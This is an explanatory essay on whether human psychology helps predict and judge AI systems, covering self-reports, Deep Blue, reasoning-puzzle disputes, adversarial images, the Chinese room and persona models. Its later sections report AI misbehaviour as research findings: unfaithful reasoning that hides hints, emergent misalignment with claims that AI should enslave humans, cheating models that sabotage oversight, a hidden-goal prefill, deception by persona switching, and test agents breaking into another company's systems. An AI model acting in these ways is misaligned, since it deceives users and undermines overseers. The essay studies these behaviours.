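The model used two processes at once. One estimated the total. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 add up to 15. The only number close to the estimate that ends in 5 is 95.

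When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They think the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, by being rewarded for predicting the right number.

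When a child describes carrying the 1, we can usually assume that she did, and a teacher can check her working, but people's descriptions of their own thinking aren't always reliable. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, yet none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Inferring a method from a description is even riskier with LLMs, because they learn from enormous numbers of human descriptions of human methods and can describe a method without using it.

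The finding concerns one model and a very small sum. A model that writes out the steps of a long calculation may depend on them, because what it has already written influences what it writes next. But the written steps can still leave out something important. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

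Some self-descriptions do depend on what is happening inside the model. Later in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey activated a model's internal pattern for a concept, such as a word in capital letters, and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is more often than luck would explain, but not often enough for a user to take such reports at face value. The same caution applies when a chatbot says that it is or isn't conscious.

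### Does experience help?

Using chatbots a lot doesn't seem to correct these intuitions. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who used chatbots often or knew more about LLMs were no better at telling them from humans. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent users were more willing than others to attribute consciousness to ChatGPT, though perhaps people who already think of it as a companion use it more.

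Neither study shows that people can't learn, because skilled intuition needs feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argued, and the people studied had very little. Jones and Bergen didn't tell players after each game whether they had been right, and an ordinary user rarely finds out which of a chatbot's answers were wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 117 participants to assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and showed them after each problem whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were marked blue and half green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI, which would succeed 72% of the time on average, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI.

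Participants chose a policy for a final set of problems. Some had seen an AI that had a name and appeared to type out its answers, as ChatGPT does. Of these, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. The others had seen the same AI described as a "black box", with no humanlike features. Of these, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave everything to the AI.

Some participants who gave everything to the AI may just have been unlucky. Someone who tried people and the AI on 15 blue problems each would, by chance, see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time. But such luck affected both groups alike, so it doesn't explain why over-reliance was more than twice as common when the AI had a name.

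## Where does dismissing AI systems as unlike us mislead?

In 1989, the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold his title. Two leading grandmasters had recently lost to chess computers. His answer, reprinted in Winter's *Garry Kasparov*, included the words "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He added that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He couldn't picture a machine writing a poem or conducting the interview.

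In February 1996 Garry Kasparov lost the first game of his match against IBM's Deep Blue. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he describes how the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. He might have offered the same sacrifice himself, because it broke up the opposing pawns and opened the board. The move stunned him because he believed that computers couldn't see such long-term consequences. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later.

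A computer could look that far ahead by ruling out most lines of play without searching them. A chess position typically allows about 35 legal moves, so six moves by each player can go in about 35¹² ways, or 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Checking them all at 100 million positions a second would take about a thousand years. But a program can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. In the best case, this leaves about 35⁶ positions, or 1.8 billion, which take 18 seconds to check. Deep Blue couldn't prune that perfectly, but it searched forcing sequences such as captures more deeply than quiet ones.

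Kasparov's prediction is an example of *mechanomorphism*, the assumption that a machine must behave like the stereotype of a rigid, mindless device. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that he expected a chess computer to play like a person with something missing, finding the logical moves but not the inspired ones. But Deep Blue searched for winning moves, and the moves that people call inspired are mostly ones that win. Later in the same game, with its king under attack, it spent two moves going after a stray pawn. A 1997 commentary on the Washington Examiner's website recalls that the experts were aghast, since no human would have dared. The same kind of search produced both this seemingly reckless decision and the earlier one that looked deeply human.

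The stereotype did contain some truth. According to Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Kasparov recovered to win the match 4–2 partly by avoiding positions that gave the computer a concrete goal to calculate towards. Knowing how Deep Blue worked helped him beat it, but he was wrong in 1989 to think he also knew what no machine would ever do.

Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, although his title was not at stake (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*). By then Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, according to WGBH's *Garry Kasparov and the Game of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the second game it declined a short-term advantage, which Kasparov, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, took as a sign of "a very human sense of danger". He had underestimated computers for years, but he then resigned a position he might have saved because he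 trusted this one not to have overlooked his escape. It had, so his trust may have lost him half a point.

### Withdrawing the word

In a talk reported by Fortune (2018), Kasparov recalled that people had expected artificial intelligence to arrive on the day a machine beat the strongest human player. When one did, many people decided that chess hadn't required intelligence after all. The 1997 commentary contrasts artificial intelligence, which tries to emulate human thinking, with successful chess machines, which "simply calculate". A saying associated with the computer scientist Larry Tesler describes this habit: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

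Some of this revision was reasonable. Before Deep Blue, people could believe that a machine would need imagination to beat a champion, and that a machine with imagination could do many other things. Fast search and a fairly simple way of scoring positions turned out to be enough. So people learned that winning at chess is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, but this gave them no reason to doubt that Deep Blue played well.

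Kasparov asked whether a computer's move is intelligent if he would have made the same move for completely different reasons. The reasons behind a move matter little for predicting who will win the next game, but a great deal for predicting whether the computer could also write a poem.

### Two biases

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers often check whether an LLM has succeeded at a task without having the ability being tested, but rarely check whether it has failed despite having that ability. The resulting mistake, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something else may have caused it. A related bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is assuming that an LLM can't be genuinely competent if its method differs from the human one, however well that method works.

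The form of a question can hide a language model's abilities. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models were sensitive to English grammar in two ways. They asked a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

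Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. In one study, people did better than language models at sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Beck's gibbons similarly improved once he raised the strings.

Obstacles inside a network can make its test score understate what it has learned. Researchers have trained small networks to do "clock arithmetic", in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Such a network can develop a general method for adding but still get new sums wrong for a while, because its memorised answers interfere with that method.

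### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of *reasoning models*, which are LLMs trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave the models puzzles that could be made harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

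The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. One of its objections, about another puzzle, was clearly right. Pairs of people had to cross a river under rules about who could be left with whom, and with a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs. The models were therefore marked down for not solving puzzles that have no solution. But this doesn't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with only three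 pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write. Models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 of them. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, after correcting an error in an earlier version of the reply.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution if 99.8% of moves are right |
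|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.03% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0% |

A 12-disk solution would therefore have fitted, but most of the models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen replies that models sometimes choose to stop early, and quotes an output that gives keeping the answer short as the reason. Stopping early can explain an unfinished answer but not an illegal move. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model working on seven disks put a disk on a smaller one at move 23. It presented its answer as complete after 63 moves, although the puzzle takes at least 127.

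The table's last column shows why a sudden collapse in accuracy needn't mean that reasoning has suddenly broken down. One wrong move spoils the whole solution, so even a very low rate of slips ruins long ones. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slips apparently also became more frequent as the puzzle grew. It was nearly perfect with five disks, which suggests at least about 99.8% accuracy per move. At that rate it should have solved most eight-disk puzzles, yet Shojaee and colleagues found almost no correct solutions in its reasoning at that size. It also made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with 10.

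Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. This suggests that they knew the method but couldn't carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. It would also explain why having the method in the prompt made no difference. But textbooks often include this program, so writing it is weak evidence that a model could have worked it out on its own.

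In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) re-tested both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When they used only solvable river crossings, it reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The length of a solution was therefore a poor guide to how hard the puzzle was.

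The failures with the Tower of Hanoi were therefore real, but Shojaee and colleagues drew too broad a conclusion from them. They didn't test any people, and most people who know the method would probably make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves if they had to write them all down without disks to look at. Such failures still matter to a user who needs a long procedure followed exactly, though that user could let the model run a program instead. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their limits are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

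### Pictures that fool classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. In a well-known example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a picture of a panda, but after a slight change to the picture it gave the label "gibbon" with over 99% confidence.

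A simplified classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose its score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and every weight has size m. If we change each pixel value by an amount ε, small enough that the picture looks the same to us, and always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.001 and changes of 0.01, the score rises by 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about ε × m × √n, or 0.004.

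Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers hadn't learned the true concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested a different explanation. They altered photographs in ways people couldn't see, so that a classifier mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled each photograph with the classifier's mistaken answer. To a person, the photographs looked mislabelled. But a new classifier trained on them got more than 60% right on ordinary photographs from ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must have contained patterns that help identify cats in ordinary photographs.

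*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* concludes that a fooled classifier is responding reasonably, but by a method unlike ours, and compares its mistakes to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even after you have measured them, and nobody infers that you don't understand length. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that one absurd mistake proves a total lack of understanding.

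The comparison has limits, because someone with access to a classifier's inner workings can alter almost any picture to mislead it, while strong optical illusions are fairly rare. This may be partly because nobody can calculate which changes would best mislead a human brain. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several classifiers at once, and found that the changes also led people to make more mistakes when they saw the pictures for only a fraction of a second.

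A system can also learn a real pattern that isn't the one it was meant to learn. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could tell which hospital an X-ray came from. This helped it predict the diagnosis, because some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, but it often did worse on X-rays from a new hospital. It isn't mechanistic chauvinism to reject this method because it stops working elsewhere, as it would be to reject it just because no doctor would use it. Millière and Rathkopf make the same distinction. They count a general method for adding as competence at addition, even if no person adds that way, but not a table of memorised sums.

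### The Chinese room and the luminous room

Some arguments against machine understanding don't depend on any test result. Searle's Chinese room, where a man follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, illustrates an argument with three premises:

- Programs only manipulate symbols according to their form.
- Minds have thoughts that are about things.
- Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce thoughts that are about things.

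Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, supports this by pointing out that Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in grammar, doesn't understand language on its own, although the person does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and, Searle thinks, still not understand a word of Chinese. Gilestro's example shows that a whole can understand when its parts don't, but it doesn't show that the system in Searle's room understands Chinese.

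In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the third premise with a parallel case. They imagined someone in the nineteenth century who rejects James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. This critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electromagnetism can't be enough for light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but waving it twice a second is hundreds of trillions of times too slow to make them visible.

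The man in Searle's room would be far too slow as well. Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), needs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need more than 4,000 years for each token. We picture him leafing through a book, which is very different from what he would have to do, so our feeling that there is no understanding in the room is weak evidence that there is none.

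Searle replied that the analogy fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physics explains how those effects amount to light. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no such effects. He was right that the Churchlands had no theory of understanding to match Maxwell's theory of light. But a running computer is a physical process too, and its program determines which of its states cause which others. The central question is whether that causal organisation is enough for understanding or whether the material also matters, and neither thought experiment settles it.

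Neither room bears on what an AI system can do. Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if his argument is sound, it gives no reason to doubt a machine's diagnosis or its proof of a theorem.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro calls it a *mimicry trap* when people define genuine intelligence so that certain beings can't qualify, whatever they do. Any success then counts as mere imitation. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in the eighteenth century. Eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had written her poems, an endorsement white poets didn't need. Thomas Jefferson still called the poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the reasoning, not the moral situations. The example fits his definition imperfectly, since Jefferson was also disparaging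 the poems.

The most useful questions in Gilestro's checklist for spotting the trap are what evidence would change the critic's mind and whether the critic would apply the same standard to people. He applies the checklist to a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which six LLMs agreed with expert ratings of unreliable news sites 85–97% of the time, while people without expertise did about as well as chance. Loru and colleagues warned that the models' apparent judgement might be an illusion, but they did not conclude from the people's failure that people lack judgement.

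Gilestro is right about the double standard, but the suspicion that a model has already seen the answers seems testable, though he calls it unfalsifiable. The models might have read the experts' ratings, or articles about those news sites, during training. Researchers could check by using sites that appeared after training ended. Gilestro's own evidence includes a project in which an AI system worked on 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced five correct solutions that seemed new. The researchers examined the system's reasoning for signs that it had retrieved the solutions.

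He also argues that LLMs can't simply be storing their training data because they are too small. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. This rules out a complete copy, but a model could still memorise a famous exam without storing most of its other training text.

A better argument comes from looking inside a model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. The model developed an internal record of which pieces were where, and when the researchers altered that record, its predicted moves changed to match. If language models only stitched words together, we should not expect to find such a record.

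Schwitzgebel and Pober's mimicry argument about consciousness avoids the trap, because they say what kind of training would make it inapplicable.

### When a failure is good evidence

The sceptics' best answer is to change a problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell in every model the researchers tested.

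This argument also passes Gilestro's test of applying the same standard to people. French researchers asked primary school pupils how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Most gave a number, often 36. We conclude that those pupils were following a routine for school problems instead of thinking about the ship, and we can conclude something similar about a model that subtracts the kiwis. We shouldn't conclude from these mistakes that either the pupils or the model can't add.

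A small change to a test is less revealing if it adds a new difficulty. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that LLMs could match people at puzzles such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse. They took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could run code to do the counting did about as well as people.

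Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have a general method or to rely on memorised patterns. If a model with the general method would fail a changed problem 10% of the time and one relying on memorised patterns would fail it 80% of the time, a failure raises the probability of memorisation from 50% to 89%. If the change also requires counting, so that even a model with the general method would fail 70% of the time, the same failure raises it only to 53%.

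The sceptics' inference is therefore strong when the change adds no new difficulty, the failures form a pattern, and people given the same change don't fail in the same way. One bizarre answer is much weaker evidence. Recent models seem to handle small changes better. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was mostly consistent across close variants of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions.

People who defend a model can also go wrong, because they can always blame a failure on another hidden obstacle. They should have to show that the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed, as Webb and colleagues tried to do by letting GPT-4 run code. Even then, a user whose version can't run code will get wrong answers.

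## Can human psychology predict how AI systems behave?

Knowing what an AI system can do doesn't tell us what it will do. We often predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their position. You can guess whether a colleague will mind your taking the last biscuit without a theory of her brain, by asking yourself whether you would mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for more than two decades, thinks this method gives confident but unreliable answers about machines.

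Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, uses a punch on the nose as one example. A person who gets punched feels an urge to punch back before thinking about it. An inexperienced AI without that urge might conclude only that it shouldn't stand there next time. To come up with retaliation by itself, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, and that hurting the attacker now might therefore prevent later punches. Our ancestors benefited from retaliating without understanding any of this. Yudkowsky argues that our instincts about minds never acquired any limit on where we apply them, because humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors met.

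### Why the method works on people

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2006 draft, published 2008), Yudkowsky explains why using our own minds to predict other people works so well. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and a random half of the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) will have all ten, so the trait will rarely benefit anyone. Even if 99% of people carry each gene, about 10% will lack at least one. Complex traits can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of the required genes. People differ in many small ways, but they share the machinery behind anger or fear, so one person's brain is a good model of another's.

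As evidence, Yudkowsky cites research suggesting that people everywhere show the same basic emotions with the same facial expressions. This may be too strong, since Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tended to see a gasping face as a threat, while Westerners associate it with fear. But Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the weaker claim that humans are much more like each other than like an arbitrary mind. He imagines a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner, and suggests that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

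Old magazine covers of an insect-like alien carrying off a woman, usually in a torn dress, show how people can build human motives into a prediction without noticing. Yudkowsky thinks the artist saw the woman as attractive in herself, mistaking his own reaction for a property of the woman. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this error the *mind projection fallacy*.

People who have this mistake pointed out to them may keep their conclusion and invent an argument for it. Yudkowsky imagines the artist replying that advanced aliens would discover how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin.

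Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who told people stories about Uncomp, a computer that could observe the whole Earth at once. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe Uncomp as if it were in one place, doing one thing at a time. The experiment supports the claim that people humanise a machine even after being told how it differs from a person. But it concerned attention and location, so it doesn't show how often people make the same mistake about motives.

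A bigger weakness of the argument from the map of possible minds is that the map doesn't show where real AI systems are. Almost every book in a library is readable, even though almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, because people write and choose books to be read. The size of the map shows only that we need a reason to expect an AI to resemble us. Training LLMs on human writing may provide one.

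### Authors and characters

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in a 2001 footnote. He allowed that a fairly stupid AI might find the idea of punching back in human literature, but added that it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic develop an idea that several earlier writers had proposed. In their account, an LLM first learns to simulate many characters because it can't predict human text well otherwise. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. On this account, we should predict an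 AI assistant's behaviour by asking what such a character would do.

This doesn't imply that the LLM itself is like a person. Marks and colleagues compare it to an author, and authors needn't share their characters' feelings.

Some odd behaviour fits the account well. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and played worse when it did. It's hard to see why a developer would reward either behaviour, but a human shopkeeper or player might act the same way. Anthropic has also found that, in several models, the pattern of activity associated with acting as the Assistant is close to those associated with helpful human professionals.

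Other characters come from stories about machines. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning as a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a well-known example in writing about AI risk. Someone who had read the same stories as the model might have guessed this answer, but knowing human psychology alone would not have been enough.

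### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia, the retrained model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave no such answers. Its answers sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

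Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. A programmer whose employer made her write insecure code for a month would probably not start wanting humanity enslaved. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as very surprising.

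The result is less strange on the persona account, in which the model infers what sort of character would give such answers. A reader of a novel in which a programmer quietly plants security flaws in his customers' software would suspect he was a villain. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code that nobody asked for. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, so three examples make them even.

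If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples are hardly evidence of a malicious persona. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the model still learned from the same insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned. The success of this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, is some of the best evidence for the persona account.

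Most of the answers were harmless, though, and if training only updated on evidence, 6,000 examples should have made malice practically certain. One possible explanation is that other characters fit the examples equally well. A well-meaning but careless programmer also writes insecure code, so no number of such examples would rule him out. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to describe later training as nothing but updating.

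Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice made suggestions such as robbing a bank.

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler parts called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training and tested the effect of strengthening each one. A feature they called the "toxic persona" had the largest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In ordinary text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

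In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found comparable features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's representation of bad characters helps cause the misalignment, since changing the representation changed the behaviour. But the misalignment differs from malice in a person. Wang and colleagues fully reversed the effect of the insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, and few malicious people reform that quickly. In a more realistic case, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.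 *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied a lot from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where it would appear.

### A workspace like ours?

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported another kind of resemblance in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory, the human brain does most of its work automatically but makes a small amount of information widely available. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this information as what we can report, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

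Gurnee and colleagues built a tool that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring how the model's internal activity affects what it later writes, averaged over many contexts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) reports that these representations have all five properties they looked for in a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate them in a band of the model's intermediate layers, between input and output. The two neuroscientists, who helped develop global workspace theory for human brains, questioned the Anthropic team during the research.

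A workspace like the human one would not give a model human-like motives, because it could hold a plan for revenge or for tidying a spreadsheet. But if it contains what the model is currently reasoning about, it might help researchers predict the model's behavior. They could read some of its plans directly and rely less on imagining what a person would do in its place.

### When no character fits

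AI assistants also do things that no sensible character would do. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the limitations of the underlying model, which they treat as an author writing the assistant as a character. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes it too, but the novelist is still writing about a chemist.

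This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the persona account hard to refute, because human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour can be explained as a bad performance. Competent behaviour that didn't come from any character would be better evidence against it.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, who would ask for help with a probability problem if a coin landed heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the message, it generally favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its assistant training had usually been close to even. The model was writing the user's words, not speaking as the Assistant. Perhaps the Assistant's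 preferences influence everything the model writes, or perhaps the model has acquired preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that deceives people without simulating a liar. The model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, a search for signs of lying in either character would find nothing, because Bob really doesn't know, but the system as a whole would still have misled the user.

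In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test was scored. Human burglars usually want something they can use or sell, so a security team that assumed the usual human motives might have protected the wrong things.

### Beliefs and desires without a human inside

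METR's description still explains what the agents did by what they wanted. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance allows us to do this without assuming that the agents resemble us. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do:

- From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. We could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by following the current through its circuits.
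- From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven if we set it for seven, even if we have no idea what is inside.
- From the *intentional stance*, we work out what it ought to believe given what it can observe, and what it ought to want given its purpose, and we predict that it will do whatever best achieves those aims.

If you leave your queen undefended, you can use the intentional stance to predict that a chess computer will probably take it. You have to treat the computer as "wanting" to win and "knowing" where the pieces are, but you don't have to treat it as greedy or excited. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about Deep Blue, which behaved as though it wanted to win without having any emotions.

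When we imagine ourselves in a machine's place, we automatically give it our own desires. With the intentional stance, we attribute desires to it separately, and we can base them on what its training rewarded and how it has behaved before. For example, an LLM that was rewarded for passing tests may pursue a high score in situations where a person would stop and worry about being caught.

The intentional stance also fails sometimes. Yudkowsky imagines an adding machine that evolved in a world where reaching 67 is an advantage. It has separate reflexes to add 4 to 63 and 5 to 62, but it adds 8 to 61. Anyone who thinks it wants to reach 67 will expect it to add 6. To predict what it will do, we have to look at its reflexes rather than its aims. Some of the stranger mistakes LLMs make may be like this.

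We can also easily find a belief and a desire that explain an action after it has happened. If the agents had stolen customers' passwords, we could have said they wanted passwords. The intentional stance is useful only if we decide what a system wants before we see what it does next.

### Which predictions have come true?

By that standard, human psychology has a mixed record. It didn't lead researchers to expect emergent misalignment, although the persona account explained it fairly well afterwards. The account has done better since. It implies that a model trained on more text about badly behaved AI systems should behave worse. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues that tested this by varying how often the training text described harmful or good AI. The assistant behaved worse with more descriptions of harmful AI and better with more of good AI.

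Yudkowsky's predictions were also only partly right. He described a young AI's mind as a "vast silent space" with no social reactions until the AI worked them out. This doesn't fit LLMs, which can express frustration without anyone training them to. But he also wrote a footnote about an AI that takes its reactions from human literature and sometimes picks the wrong one. That describes Gemini's panicked responses well, though he wrote it more than twenty years before them.

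The two sides disagree most clearly about revenge. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the argument that AI systems will turn on us because we made them work without pay. A machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that produce resentment in people, so we can't assume it will resent anything. Marks and colleagues take the possibility seriously because a model trained on many stories about mistreated workers might simulate an Assistant who resents its developer. The model might then sabotage the developer's work, which would do the same damage whether or not anyone felt resentful.

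So far, there is little sign that AI systems resent their developers. Marks and colleagues say that, in their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 hasn't expressed resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. This is only weak evidence against a resentful character, because training can also teach a model what not to say.

### Will more reinforcement learning weaken the analogy?

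In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a system for its results, and the system doesn't need human examples to imitate. Programs that started with random settings and learned only this way became better than any human at chess and Go. Their strategies didn't come from characters in human writing. If developers rely more on this kind of training, LLMs might become less human-like too.

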